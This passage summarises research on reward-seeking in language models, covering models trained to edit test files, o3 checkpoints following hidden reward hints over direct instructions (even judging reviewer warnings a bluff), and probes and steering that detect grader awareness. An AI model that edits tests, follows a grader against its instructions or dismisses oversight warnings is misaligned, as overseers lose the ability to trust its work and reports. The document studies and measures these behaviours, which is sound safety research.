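### Models trained to hack

Højmark and colleagues then measured the two models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks until they learned to edit the test files. The models were versions of gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

On short Python tasks with a choice between comprehensions and loops, the average gap in favour of the grader's choice rose from 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the hacking version. In Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15.

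The documents never mentioned test files, and editing a test does not in itself teach a model to prefer comprehensions. In gpt-oss-120b at least, training on one hack seems to have strengthened a more general tendency to do what the grader rewards, as the generality argument predicts. The o3 checkpoints developed a similar tendency even though successful hacking was very rare in their training, so hacking may be one way to produce it but is probably not the only one.

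Kimi's change may have been much smaller for at least two reasons. Redwood Research's impression was that the hacking training had a stronger effect on gpt-oss-120b and that gpt-oss-120b reasoned more openly about reward. The documents also concerned OpenAI's grader and leadership, which are less clearly Kimi's own because another company made Kimi. In the scenario with the promise, Kimi's gaps were smaller after the hacking training, or even negative, but very uncertain.

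Small gaps are generally hard to interpret. The researchers had to revise their documents and training recipe many times before the method worked reliably, and with an unfamiliar model they couldn't be sure whether a small gap meant that the model did little reward-seeking or that the documents were ineffective.

### Limits of the measurements

The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from a single reinforcement learning run. The o3 checkpoints had no safety training, so the results don't establish how far the released o3 follows its grader. Most of the tasks were short and simple, while the greatest worry is about models that work unsupervised for long periods. The models also used what they had learned from the documents less reliably in more complicated environments.

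Fine-tuning could have changed the models in ways unrelated to their beliefs, and Højmark and colleagues didn't compare them before and after on a broad range of unrelated prompts. Each reported rate also comes from a single fine-tuned model. When they repeated one setting five times on a smaller model, the final rates ranged only from 82 to 86 per cent. But the five sets of documents overlapped by more than four-fifths, so fully independent repeats would probably vary more.

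A positive gap means only that the grader had more influence than the particular authority set against it. An authority the researchers didn't test, such as OpenAI's published specification of how its models should behave, might have more influence than either. The method may also stop working as models improve, if they begin to detect implanted beliefs.

The results also apply only to the kinds of task that Højmark and colleagues tested, so they are compatible with reports that models rarely cheat in everyday use.

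### Grader awareness inside the network

A model can be guided by thoughts about its grader without writing them down. Højmark and colleagues summarise evidence of this from the system cards that Anthropic published with its models in 2026. (A system card is a developer's report on a new model's abilities and risks.)

Anthropic monitored activity inside Claude Opus 4.8's network. In about 5 per cent of the training episodes sampled, it found signs of grader awareness even though neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading.

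For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic used linear probes, which are simple formulas fitted to a network's internal activity to detect some property. The probes distinguished environments that were easier to hack from harder ones. This distinction grew during training, as did reasoning about graders that the model did not write out. Anthropic also steered the model, changing its internal activity to weaken its representation of the grader. This changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward.

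Steering is better evidence than probing, because a network can represent something that doesn't affect its behaviour. The fall in reward suggests that the representation of the grader helped the model score well, but it is weaker evidence that the model pursues reward. An honest programmer also uses knowledge of how someone will check the work, for instance to return results in the right format, and would score lower without it.

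### Hints about reward

*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* uses prompts in which a direct instruction conflicts with a hint about what will be rewarded. For example, a prompt may tell the model to answer with an even number but hint that an odd number will be rewarded. The experiment compared an early and a late checkpoint from the o3 training run with the released o3, which had also gone through safety training.

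Rewording the instructions greatly changed how often the models followed the hint, but the late checkpoint consistently followed it more than the other two. It did so even when the hint was in Brainfuck, a notoriously hard-to-read programming language, which it decoded in its reasoning. It still sometimes used the hint when told that doing so would be misaligned, and when warned that people would review its reasoning every time it did. In some runs it decided that the warning was a bluff.

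Because the hint is in the prompt, the model could treat the exercise as a puzzle and the hint as a clue. *Models may behave worse when eval aware* raises this problem for alignment tests in general. A model that thinks it is solving a puzzle or playing a role in a story may do things it wouldn't do in real use. The explicit warnings make an innocent misunderstanding less likely here, but they don't rule it out, because a model that suspects a trick can treat the warnings as part of it.

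Readers of the toy experiment disagreed about what kind of reward-seeker the late checkpoint was. One argued that only a model seeking almost purely reward on the episode would use the hint so openly, since a schemer would avoid exposing itself. The experiment's author replied that capabilities training had never given the model a reason to look well behaved. The author added that a model with a long-term aim could have learned to go for the reward every time because that worked, without thinking about its aim in most tasks.

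An honest test of the kind Redwood Research proposes might settle the question, but the author doubts it would work on this model. The model reasons so much about what its testers want it to think that it would probably look for a trick even in a truthful offer. Contrastive fine-tuning avoids some of that suspicion, but Højmark and colleagues count both motives as reward-seeking, so the gaps they measured don't show whether a model values reward for its own sake.
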